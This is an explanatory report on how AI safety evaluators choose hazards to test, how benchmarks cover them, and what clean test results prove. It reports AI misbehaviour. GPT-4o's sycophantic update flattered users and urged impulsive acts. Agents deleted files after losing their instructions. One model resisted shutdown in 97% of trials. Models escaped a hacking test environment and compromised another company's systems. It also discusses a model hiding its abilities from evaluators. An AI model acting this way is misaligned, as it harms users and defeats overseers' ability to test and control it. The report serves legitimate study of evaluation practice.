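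Cost also limits what evaluators test. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing began. The alternative is to keep using published flaws, which may have appeared in a model's training data.

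Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. He attributed the short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to this dependence. Axios does not report that any tester avoided a subject to please a company, but a tester who needs access to the next model has a reason to choose tests that the developer will find reasonable and convenient.

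Evaluators may have to test for misalignment first, wherever it ranks by expected harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model will already do harm during training or internal testing.

### Weighing danger against cost

A simple rule combines most of these grounds. For each hazard, the evaluator estimates the probability that releasing the model will lead to the loss, the size of that loss, the test's sensitivity and the cost of the test:

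priority = probability × sensitivity × loss ÷ cost

The product of the first three terms is the expected loss that the test averts. Uplift and the number of capable actors affect the probability, while a shortage of experts or test material increases the staff time needed or lowers the test's sensitivity. Suppose an evaluator is choosing between two hazards, with losses measured in millions of dollars and staff time in weeks.

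| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 10% |
| Loss | 1,000 | 100 |
| Expected loss with no test | 20 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Expected loss averted | 6 | 9 |
| Cost | 10 | 3 |
| Averted per week | 0.6 | 3 |

The evaluator is right to test for hazard B first. That test averts 9 units of expected loss for three weeks' work, while the test for hazard A averts 6 for ten weeks' work. A carries twice the expected loss of B, but the evaluator's only test for it is weak and laborious.

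Suppose the result on B is clean. The test would have missed a dangerous ability one time in ten, so the probability of B falls from 10% to about 1.1%, and its expected loss falls from 10 to 1.1. A's expected loss is still 20, so the total falls from 30 to about 21, and A accounts for 95% of what remains. The evaluator chose the right hazard to test first and got a clean result from a good test, but the total expected loss fell by only about 30%.

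The calculation assumes that the hazards are independent, so a clean result on B is no evidence about A. It also assumes that there are no false alarms and that the model's ability doesn't change after the test. Finally, it assumes that detection prevents the whole loss, which requires somebody to act on the result and the remedy to work. If the developer acted on only half of the warnings, the expected loss averted would halve. The inputs are also guesses, and the sensitivity may be the hardest to estimate, since nobody can count the dangerous abilities that a test has missed.

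An evaluator who uses the rule properly goes on to test for A after testing for B. A second test for B, equally sensitive and with independent errors, would take another three weeks and avert at most about 1, or 0.33 a week, while the test for A would still avert 0.6 a week. Problems arise when the evaluator runs out of time after the first test, or when readers of the result assume that the first test dealt with the largest risk.

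Another weakness of the rule is that it takes the existing tests as fixed. Suppose five weeks of development would raise the sensitivity of A's test from 0.3 to 0.9. The test would then avert 18 for a total of 15 weeks, or 1.2 a week, twice as much as the weak version. The gain per week would be even higher if the evaluator could reuse the test on later models, since the development is only done once. An evaluator who compares only existing tests will keep ranking A second because its test is weak, and so will never improve the test. The biological capabilities that Shanghai AI Lab set aside because it lacked a benchmark could easily end up in this position.

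### When the worst hazard should go first

Another approach is to test for the most severe hazard first, whatever its probability or the cost of the test. In the example, B ranks ahead of A by a factor of five, so A should go first if the estimates overstate B's advantage by more than that.

Evaluators could mistakenly rank A below B if their estimate of A's probability is too low. A would rank above B if its probability were above 10%. Evaluators often have the least evidence about the probabilities of the worst hazards, because there are no past cases to count. In the MIT survey, experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophic outcomes. When the true probability could as easily be 10% as the estimated 2%, the size of the loss may be a better guide to what to test first than the loss multiplied by its probability.

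Evaluators would also test A first if they counted its loss as more than 5,000. Expected loss treats one disaster with a loss of 1,000 as equal to ten with losses of 100 each. This is reasonable when a society can recover from the losses, but not for an engineered pandemic that kills a large part of the population, because society may not recover.

Finally, B's loss could be smaller than it looks because the developer can reduce it after release. If monitoring and quick corrections would cut that loss from 100 to below 20, evaluators should test A first. Fraud through a company's own chatbot might be an example, since the company can watch for it and close accounts. This would not work for an open-weight model.

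Severity-first testing lets anyone move a hazard to the front by imagining a large enough disaster. It can also direct money to tests that barely work. The test for A has a sensitivity of 0.3, so a clean result would lower A's probability only from 2% to about 1.4%. If the tests for A and B both came out clean, about 15 of the original 30 in expected loss would remain, nearly all of it in A. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a catastrophic risk that nobody can effectively reduce may call for a different response, such as restricting deployment. The same could apply to a severe hazard without a good test. The developer could limit who gets the model while the evaluator spends the ten weeks building a better test.

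## Which hazards go untested, and what has gone wrong there

Evaluators may never test the hazards they leave until last. No complete list of these hazards exists, but several research groups have counted what current tests cover. They found many tests for biased, offensive or false text, and far fewer for AI systems that act in ways their operators can't see or stop.

### What published benchmarks cover

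*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest count, covering 210 safety benchmarks. The team searched the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, plus a preprint library, for papers with "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy" in the title or abstract. Two of the five authors first coded ten items to agree on what the categories meant. All five then divided up the collection, and a second author checked each coding. The team found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure.

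The benchmarks were sorted by whether people who work on AI safety are aware of the risk and whether anyone has evidence of how it comes about.

| Type of risk | Example | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | Toxic text | 170 | 81% |
| Anticipated but poorly understood | New ways around a model's safety training | 33 | 16% |
| Documented, but not treated as a safety risk | Errors on data unlike the training data | 5 | 2% |
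| Unforeseen | Herd behaviour among AI agents | 2 | 1% |

The 170 benchmarks in the first row mostly use preset triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts that have made models fail before. A model can pass such a test and still fail when someone invents a new prompt. The 33 in the second row include programs that keep altering a prompt until a version works.

Understandably, only two benchmarks deal with unforeseen risks, since most benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks and somebody has to think of a hazard before writing a task about it. The five in the third row are harder to excuse, because researchers in other fields have already described those problems and safety testers could borrow their work.

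The benchmarks also test a limited range of conditions of use. In 143 of the 210 (68%), the tester sends the model a single message and scores the reply. This leaves out a person who confides in a chatbot every evening for months, and an attacker who works up to a dangerous request over twenty messages. Yu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark state explicitly which risks it covers, but only 72 (34%) do. Users of the other 138 have to infer the risks from the test questions.

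Yu and colleagues describe their exact counts as indicative. They stopped when they had seen every kind of pattern, which works better for finding out what types of benchmark exist than for estimating how common each type is. The gap between 170 and 33 is too large for this to matter much, but the difference between five and two could easily be chance.

### Agents that forget their instructions

Agents can cause harm directly, for example by deleting files or sending money. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, May 2026) compared 40 agent safety benchmarks against ten categories of risk and recorded whether each risk was a benchmark's main focus, a side issue or absent.

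Risks from several agents working together had the most benchmarks, with nine. Memory had seven, and autonomy and privacy had six each. No benchmark was mainly about robustness, though seven touched on it. Robustness includes whether an agent behaves equally safely in two versions of the same situation, and whether one invented fact sets off a chain of wrong actions.

Even a category with many benchmarks can have a serious gap. Six of the seven memory benchmarks deal only with memory, and all six involve an attacker who plants harmful material in the agent's memory or in the documents it consults. But an agent can also lose its safety instructions without an attacker. When its context (the text it can consider at one time) fills up, the software often replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit those instructions.

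Suppose a user tells an agent to tidy a mailbox and to ask before deleting anything. After several thousand emails, the software summarises the conversation but leaves out the instruction to ask, and the agent starts deleting emails without asking. Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents took destructive actions after losing instructions this way. None of the 40 benchmarks tests for this failure. A simple test would give an agent the instruction, fill its context, and check whether it still asks.

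The test settings are also narrow. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 use a sandbox, an isolated environment that often contains imitation tools. Four run real tools in sealed-off containers, one uses live systems, and one has another language model generate the tools' responses. In 26 benchmarks the agent gets only a fixed, limited set of tools, so it may pass because it had no means of doing damage rather than because it behaves well.

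More realistic tests tend to find more unsafe behaviour. In one test that used real tools in containers, agents acted unsafely in 50 to 86% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to, even though the user had asked for nothing harmful. Li and colleagues conclude that sandboxes make agents look safer than they are. This is plausible, but the benchmarks also use different tasks, so realism may explain only part of the difference in results. Some gap between tests and real use will probably remain, because it would be unsafe to test a dangerous agent on live systems such as a bank's.

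Tests can also miss violations when they check only the final output. In a benchmark that measured leaks of private data by groups of agents, audits of the final output alone missed 41.7% of the violations, because the agents also leaked data in messages to each other.

One author assigned the risk categories. Three language models then checked the entries for mistakes and suggested no change to 99.1% of them, but Li and colleagues warn that this figure overstates reliability because the models had access to the existing answers. Another coder might well disagree about which risk is a benchmark's main concern. The finding about lost instructions is more reliable, because it is easier to check that a type of test is missing altogether.

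### Questions about loss of control

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match 194,955 individual questions from six benchmarks to the model abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. Leading developers commonly report five of the six benchmarks. The team had first compared the language model's answers with those of human experts on 597 questions and found substantial agreement.

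| What the questions test | Number |
|---|---|
| Making up false information | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Seeking power or resisting correction | 15 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

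The last three abilities are central to most accounts of how people could lose control of an AI system. Prandi and colleagues find 844 questions relevant to loss of control, but all except 31 are about misalignment. The 813 misalignment questions mostly test whether the model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams, and a model could answer all of them correctly and still disobey its operators.

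Broad categories can also make coverage look better than it is. The team groups 88% of the questions under harmful manipulation, one of the four risks the Code names. The figure is so high because the group includes every question about false information or bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, are about the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

These zeros come from six benchmarks that weren't designed to measure dangerous abilities. Five are general tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness or bias, and the sixth is a set of very hard expert questions. Specialised tests for loss of control do exist. Li and colleagues list one with 86 tasks on whether an agent can copy itself to other computers, and others on sabotage and resistance to shutdown. But the count by Prandi and colleagues shows that a developer who reports only the usual benchmarks has no evidence on these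 abilities, even if the model has answered many thousands of questions.

### What companies report testing

Developers also run private tests, so the published benchmarks cover only some of the testing. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compares what nine companies disclosed about their flagship models up to 3 June 2026. The table's columns on weapons and hacking come from that index, and the other two come from the institute's November 2025 comparison of eight companies. A dash means that the company disclosed no such risk assessment, though it may have done one.

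| Company | Biology and chemistry, 2026 | Hacking, 2026 | Automated AI research, 2025 | Misalignment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral | – | – | Not included | Not included |

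Companies that test for any hazards usually begin with weapons and hacking, and the first hazard they leave out is automated AI research. In 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute still found no data on this from xAI. They credited Alibaba with disclosing some misaligned tendencies in its models, so the dash for Alibaba in the last column may be out of date. Z.ai published a hacking score, but only as a measure of performance.

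A "yes" for whether a hazard was tested can reflect very different amounts of work. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability with professional-level challenges, 15 simulated networks and attempts to hack widely used software, and three outside organisations ran their own tests. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported results on two public benchmarks.

Chemistry tends to get less attention than biology, even though companies usually report the two together. In 2025 Anthropic ran no tests for chemical risk on Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the Future of Life Institute. By 2026 it had added some, but its expert panel for Claude Opus 4.7 had nine biologists and two chemists.

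The index's seven reviewers also looked for gaps that the companies share and found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model, although Google cited early results from an outside laboratory's trial. Companies also said little about the risks of using a new model internally before release. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing did not finish until after a period of broad use inside the company.

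One reviewer criticised the companies for an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and for not discussing how they choose risks. The table is also narrow. It has no column for fraud, manipulation or harm to vulnerable users, so a company with four "yes" entries may have tested for none of these. The Future of Life Institute does, however, grade companies separately on harms that have already happened, citing lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides.

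### Why the same hazards keep getting tested

The counts above suggest a selection effect, meaning that untested hazards differ systematically from tested ones. If evaluators picked hazards at random, the two groups would be alike on average. Direct evidence supports some of the likely causes of this effect, while others are inferences.

Most safety benchmarks are easy to score. Yu and colleagues write that current benchmarks mostly use preset prompts "optimized for ease of measurement", and in 166 of the 210 benchmarks they surveyed (79%), the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. In 28 of the 40 agent benchmarks, a fixed rule decides the score, such as whether the agent deleted a file. No such rule exists for harm that builds up over weeks or depends on who is listening. The surveys did not ask benchmark authors why they chose their hazards, so we can't be sure that easy scoring drove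 the choice. But OpenAI tracks a hazard only if it can be measured, and Shanghai AI Lab left out three biological abilities because they had no standard benchmark.

Evaluators also reuse existing datasets. All five developers whose reports Prandi and colleagues examined used the same general knowledge test, MMLU. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index in December that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Four of its five components are existing public evaluations, and the fifth tests whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. Artificial Analysis calls the index a first step, but a reader who sees only its name could take a high score to mean that a model is safe in general.

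Reusing benchmarks makes results comparable and saves money, but it also repeats their blind spots. In Prandi and colleagues' sample, one benchmark supplies 96% of the questions on bias. It covers nine characteristics, such as race and gender, from a mainly Western point of view, so anyone who relies on it will miss prejudices that matter elsewhere.

There is also direct evidence that secrecy and security narrow the tests. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google left two tasks out of a set on AI research because they required internet access. Meta ran its sensitive biological and chemical tests on isolated computers without outside tools, so the results are a lower bound on what the model can do. Secrecy can also make testing look narrower than it was, because a company or government may have tested a hazard without disclosing it. Some of the dashes in the table could therefore be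 gaps in disclosure rather than in testing.

The idea that funders influence which hazards get tested is an inference. Developers pay for much of the testing, and they have a commercial reason to look for faults that annoy customers, such as made-up facts. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also offer to pay outside testers. But companies spend heavily on tests for biological weapons, which few customers ask about, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. To settle the question, someone would have to record who paid for each benchmark and compare the hazards tested, which none of these surveys does.

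A preference for striking results may also explain why some hazards go untested, though this too is an inference. Most of the agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues summarise come with an alarming figure, such as one model that resisted shutdown in 97% of trials. Journals and conferences may prefer such findings, or agents may really be that unsafe. Such a preference would discourage researchers from testing for abilities that models don't yet have, because a test that every model passes doesn't produce a striking result. Evaluators would then have no early results to compare with when one of those abilities appeared.

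Some of these gaps in testing probably also have a historical cause. Prandi and colleagues suggest that benchmarks concentrate on bias and misinformation because people noticed those failures first, which makes testing "reactive to past failures". Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in model performance when they tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk in *ForesightSafety Bench*. Nearly all the models did well on long-established concerns such as hateful or illegal content, and worse on newer ones such as risky autonomy, scientific misuse and loss of control.

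Tong and colleagues' explanation is that developers have trained their models on the older risks for years. If so, testing a hazard leads developers to fix it, and untested hazards stay as they were. Alternatively, the newer tests may be harder. The study does not compare old and new risks on tests of equal difficulty, so it can't show which explanation is right.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

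OpenAI has described in detail how an untested behaviour reached the public. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the following week.

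The update had passed OpenAI's tests. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The company also ran its usual safety checks, which covered severe risks and answers to questions about topics such as suicide. None of the tests that decided whether a model could be released measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time.

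As a test for sycophancy, the user trial was worse than none. People often like a chatbot that agrees with them, so a trial that measures what they like will favour a sycophantic model. OpenAI had also begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened another training signal that had limited sycophancy.

Missing coverage was only part of the problem, because OpenAI also had a warning it could have acted on. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company weighed this against the good scores and the positive trial, released the update, and later called that the wrong decision. A score for sycophancy might have prevented the release, since an impression is easier to overrule than a number.

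Researchers had already found sycophancy in 2022 through an open-ended search, in which a language model wrote large numbers of test questions. The resulting benchmark is one of two that Yu and colleagues place in the "unforeseen" category. When the model was released more than two years later, OpenAI's pre-release testing still did not include a test for sycophancy. After the incident, OpenAI promised to add one and to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Its August 2025 report on GPT-5 includes results on sycophancy.

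### Emotional reliance

In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also said that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its release process. Emotional reliance is an attachment to the chatbot that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

Until October 2025, OpenAI's baseline safety tests in this area covered suicide and self-harm. That month, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the baseline tests for future models. It had released GPT-5 to the public two months earlier, before the new rule applied.

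OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened attachment. That would be 1.2 million people, based on the company's figure that month of 800 million weekly users. On a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 50% of cases and an updated version did so in 97%. The improvement shows how much a developer can change once it measures a hazard. It is less clear how much harm the earlier gap in testing did, because signs of attachment in a conversation don't prove that the person is worse off. OpenAI also wrote both the test and the definition of a good answer.

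In another case, the harm happened during testing. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face.

### Harms that leave no record

Cases like these show that serious problems can arise outside the tests that decide a release. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because nobody publishes accounts of untested hazards that turned out to be harmless. A developer may leave hundreds of possible hazards untested, and most may never cause trouble.

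The public may also never hear about a successful test, because when a developer finds a dangerous flaw and fixes it before release, no incident follows. Suppose a model has five flaws in tested areas and five in untested ones. The tests catch four of the first five, and the developer fixes them. After release, people discover one flaw in a tested area and five in untested ones.

A list of incidents alone can't show whether testing works. People would discover the same six flaws whether the tests had caught others or the tested areas had contained only one flaw to begin with and the tests had caught nothing. To tell which happened, we would also need to know what the tests found before release, which developers disclose only in part.

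The absence of an incident is just as ambiguous. If no one has used a model to make a biological weapon, the tests and safeguards may have prevented it, or no one may have tried.

The known cases also over-represent harms that are easy to notice. Millions of people could see within days that GPT-4o had started flattering its users, but a model that gave slightly worse medical advice, or slowly made people more dependent on it, could go unnoticed for years. All three cases come from OpenAI, but this doesn't show that its testing is worse than that of other companies. OpenAI has a very large number of users and publishes accounts of its mistakes, so its failures are more likely to become known than those of a company that discloses nothing.

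## What a clean result on one hazard says about the others

Anyone who uses a clean result to judge a model has to draw conclusions beyond the trials in the test. They infer how the model would handle similar cases, then whether it lacks the ability altogether, then whether it is safe on hazards nobody tested. Statistics can settle much of the first inference, but the later ones rest increasingly on assumptions.

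### How much a run of clean trials rules out

Say an evaluator sends a model 300 dangerous requests of one kind and gets no harmful answers. Let n be the number of trials, here 300, and let p be the model's true failure rate, meaning the share of all such requests that it would answer harmfully. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, the evaluator sets this chance to 5%:

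(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 trials, p is about 1%. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean run, so 1% is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30, but warns against concluding from zero events that a drug does not cause the effect. It advises checking how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects, how many patients they included and how long they followed them.

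An evaluator of AI models has to ask similar questions. If the grader recognises only half of the harmful answers, the bound doubles to 2%. If the 300 requests are 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the model treats every wording alike, the evaluator has only 30 independent trials, so the bound rises to about 10%. The bound also applies only to the kind of request in the sample, such as a novice's questions about bacteria.

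Even a low bound on the failure rate can allow a lot of harm. If users send 100,000 such requests a year, a 1% failure rate means 1,000 harmful answers. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the evaluator would need 300,000 trials without a failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between two possible failure rates, one half the other. With 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, a clean result cuts the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it cuts the odds by only about a quarter, and for 0.001% and 0.0005%, it barely changes them.

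Kaur uses these figures to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. For common harms, a clean result can provide more evidence than a single failure, 1.4 times as much at the 1% rate. But both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate would average about five failures in 520 prompts. Kaur also points out that one reproducible failure outweighs any number of clean trials when the question is whether the model can produce the harmful answer at all.

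For rare harms, using a test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones helps more than running more trials. In one of Kaur's examples, a red team would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to lower the odds as much when testing for a failure rate of 0.1%. But a red team that succeeds equally often against safe and dangerous models provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

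### A trial with 20 people

Trials with human participants are usually far smaller than benchmarks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one the company ran before releasing Beam, an open-weight model. Twenty people with no scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory. Ten could use only Beam, and the other ten only Kimi K3, another open-weight model. A specialist marked the plans against 14 weighted indicators, and nobody tested them in a laboratory.

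The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

Reflection AI acknowledges the trial's limits, including the small sample, the single pathogen and the lack of statistical significance. It then says that, given the sample size and the outlier, it can "only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". A small sample is a reason to call the trial inconclusive, so this claim is much stronger than the data support, even though the word "only" makes it sound cautious.

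The trial also had no group without AI, so it could compare Beam with Kimi K3 but could not measure the uplift from either. If one person in ten with no scientific education can score 56 with Kimi K3, material uplift from that model seems hard to rule out.

None of Beam's ten users came close to 56 points. The 3/n shortcut is too inaccurate for so few people, but the full equation gives a rough upper bound of 26%. The result is therefore compatible with one novice in four writing such a plan with Beam's help.

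In its overall assessment, Reflection AI calls Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial" compared with other open-weight models and rates the risk as "Limited", meaning no material change in the threat. This is easier to defend than the sentence about novices, because it also draws on knowledge tests, agent tasks, refusal tests and an outside evaluation. It is also a narrower claim, because it only compares Beam with other models. If Kimi K3 already gave novices dangerous help, Beam could give them similar help and still be rated "Limited".

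Another trial shows how to word such a result better. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial of AI help for novices in a physical laboratory. Novices with AI were no more likely to complete the main series of tasks, "though low event rates in both arms limit informativeness". So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

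### Whether failure shows a lack of ability

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish a minimum level of ability but not a maximum. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that the prompts, tools and number of attempts used did not bring out the ability. No principled method exists for checking whether better elicitation would have succeeded, so they do not regard the failure as strong evidence that the ability is missing.

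On one hacking benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. The first result greatly understated what the model could do.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls the idea that tests show only a minimum level of ability "a commonplace", and adds that the evaluator's own limits matter too. For example, an examiner who cannot tell red from green could never find out that a person with full colour vision was answering every question as a colour-blind person would. But a colour-blind person could not pass as having full colour vision if the examiner could see both colours.

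Mahran proves a general version of this. A model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can pass as the evaluator's equal, and if the imitation is exact, further elicitation won't expose it. A safety case that relies only on behaviour to show that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model is cooperating. The proof leaves open whether any real model could work out and maintain such an imitation.

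Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* responds to the worry about missed abilities. In many cases, an evaluator only needs to know the most that a particular set of people could get out of a model, not the most it could ever do. A red team can stand in for those people if it is at least as capable as they are. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model. The team can work on a similar task or on easier components of the dangerous one, and the developer can repeat the test as elicitation methods improve.

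Barnett and Thiergart agree that evaluators could assess misuse if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, and they think evaluators could probably beat amateurs. But they doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, especially against states. Their objection is stronger for a misaligned model acting by itself, because it might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out.

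Redwood Research's reply is strongest when the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can respond to new methods. It is much weaker for an open-weight model like Beam, because no red team can stand in for everyone who will ever work on the weights.

Evaluators can also elicit more ability by running fewer, more careful tests. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends using a small number of realistic tasks and having a person step in when a refusal, a CAPTCHA or a broken server stops the model for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A person can do this for a few tasks but not practically for hundreds. Stepping in raises the minimum ability that the evaluator can establish, bringing it closer to the model's maximum, though nobody can measure the remaining gap.

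It is still unsettled how hard evaluators should try to elicit a model's capabilities. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind aims to match the effort of a motivated bad actor, but concedes that elicitation can always be improved, so there is no clear point at which to stop. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

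A clean result can still count as evidence without setting a maximum. How much it counts depends on the test's sensitivity. If the test never raises a false alarm, the chance that the ability is present after a clean result is

prior × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − prior × s)

where "prior" is the chance before the test and s is the sensitivity. With a prior of 10% and a sensitivity of 0.8, the chance falls to 2.2%. If weak elicitation cuts the sensitivity to 0.2, it falls only to 8.2%. The disagreement with Barnett and Thiergart is therefore partly about what value of s an evaluator can justify.

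### From one subdomain to four

In a hypothetical hazard domain with four subdomains, an evaluator believes before any testing that the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous in each. The evaluator tests one subdomain and gets a clean result. The test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and produces no false alarms.

If the dangers are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous in at least one of the four subdomains is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%, before testing. After a clean result in one subdomain, the chance of danger there falls to 2.2%, while the others stay at 10% each. The overall chance falls to 1 − 0.978 × 0.9³, or 28.7%, so a good test of a quarter of the domain has removed only about a sixth of the risk.

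The dangers may instead have a shared cause, such as general skill at solving laboratory problems. Say there is a 5% chance that such a cause makes the model dangerous in all four subdomains. Otherwise, each subdomain has an independent chance of about 5.3%, which keeps the total for each at 10% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053).

| Chance of danger | Independent: before | Independent: after | Shared cause: before | Shared cause: after |
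|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested subdomain | 10% | 2.2% | 10% | 2.2% |
| Each untested subdomain | 10% | 10% | 10% | 6.3% |
| At least one of the four | 34.4% | 28.7% | 23.5% | 16.8% |

If the dangers share a cause, the clean result lowers the risk by more than a quarter. The test would probably have found a danger if the cause were present, so the clean result lowers the chance of the cause from 5% to 1.1%. The untested subdomains are therefore less likely to be dangerous too. If the dangers are independent, the test provides no information about the untested subdomains.

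The starting figure of 23.5% is lower because the dangers tend to occur together. But the same correlation means that if the test had found a danger, the chance of danger in each of the other subdomains would have risen from 10% to about 53%.

Tests can also share weaknesses. Suppose the evaluator goes on to test all four subdomains and every result is clean. If each test misses dangers independently of the others, the chance of the shared cause falls to about 0.01%. But if there is also a 20% chance that a common problem, such as poor prompting or a model that hides its abilities, makes all four tests miss dangers at once, the chance of the shared cause falls only to about 1.2%, over a hundred times as high.

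### Why the evaluator chose that slice

In these calculations, all four subdomains were equally likely to be dangerous, so it made no difference which one the evaluator tested. In practice, the choice can make a large difference. If the dangers are still independent, but one subdomain has a 25% chance of being dangerous and the other three have a 5% chance each, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 35.7%.

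A clean result on the most worrying subdomain lowers this chance to 19.6%, but a clean result on one of the others, chosen because questions for it already exist, lowers it only to 33.0%. The evaluator could truthfully report either result as one clean subdomain in four, so readers need to know why the evaluator chose that subdomain and whether they made that choice before anyone had seen the results. An evaluator who tests all four and reports only the clean one gives readers hardly any evidence.

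An evaluator's budget can be better spent on a subdomain other than the most worrying one, since the test for that one may be weak or expensive. But if the evaluator chose a subdomain for convenience, a clean result there should carry less weight as evidence about the others.

An evaluator might also choose a slice because all the dangerous abilities depend on it. Suppose a model can't help anyone make any of four weapons unless it can diagnose a failed experiment. The evaluator can then test for that skill alone, because a model without it can't provide the dangerous help in any of the four subdomains. The skill may also be easier and safer to test than the weapons work.

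Suppose the model has a 40% chance of having the skill. If it does, each subdomain independently has a 25% chance of being dangerous, and if it does not, none is. Each subdomain again has a 10% chance of being dangerous overall, and the chance that at least one is dangerous is 27.3%. A clean test of one subdomain, with a sensitivity of 0.8, would lower this to 21.0%, while a clean test of the skill with the same sensitivity would lower it to 8.0%.

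However, testing for the skill produces more warnings. The test will detect the skill in 32% of cases, and in nearly a third of those the model will not be dangerous in any subdomain. After each detection, the evaluator still has to test the subdomains.

The argument also fails if the model doesn't need the skill itself, for example because the user already has it or a software tool supplies it. If a fifth of the original 27.3% comes from such cases, a clean test lowers the figure to about 14.5% rather than 8.0%.

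Barnett and Thiergart raise further objections to using easier skills as an early warning of what future models will do. The easier skill and the dangerous ability might appear at the same time, or so close together that the next round of tests misses the gap. They also note that a model that narrowly fails at every component of a task might learn what it lacks from material in its context. A clear failure at an easier skill is therefore much better evidence than a narrow one.

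### Uneven abilities

All these inferences are weaker if a model's abilities are uneven. Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open models on several biology tests. Beam came first on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, joint third on practical virology, and eighth on two tests of more general biology. It came eleventh on two tasks that involved designing DNA sequences with software tools. An evaluator who had run only the design tasks would have thought Beam one of the weaker models in biology, despite its first place on the pathogen questions.

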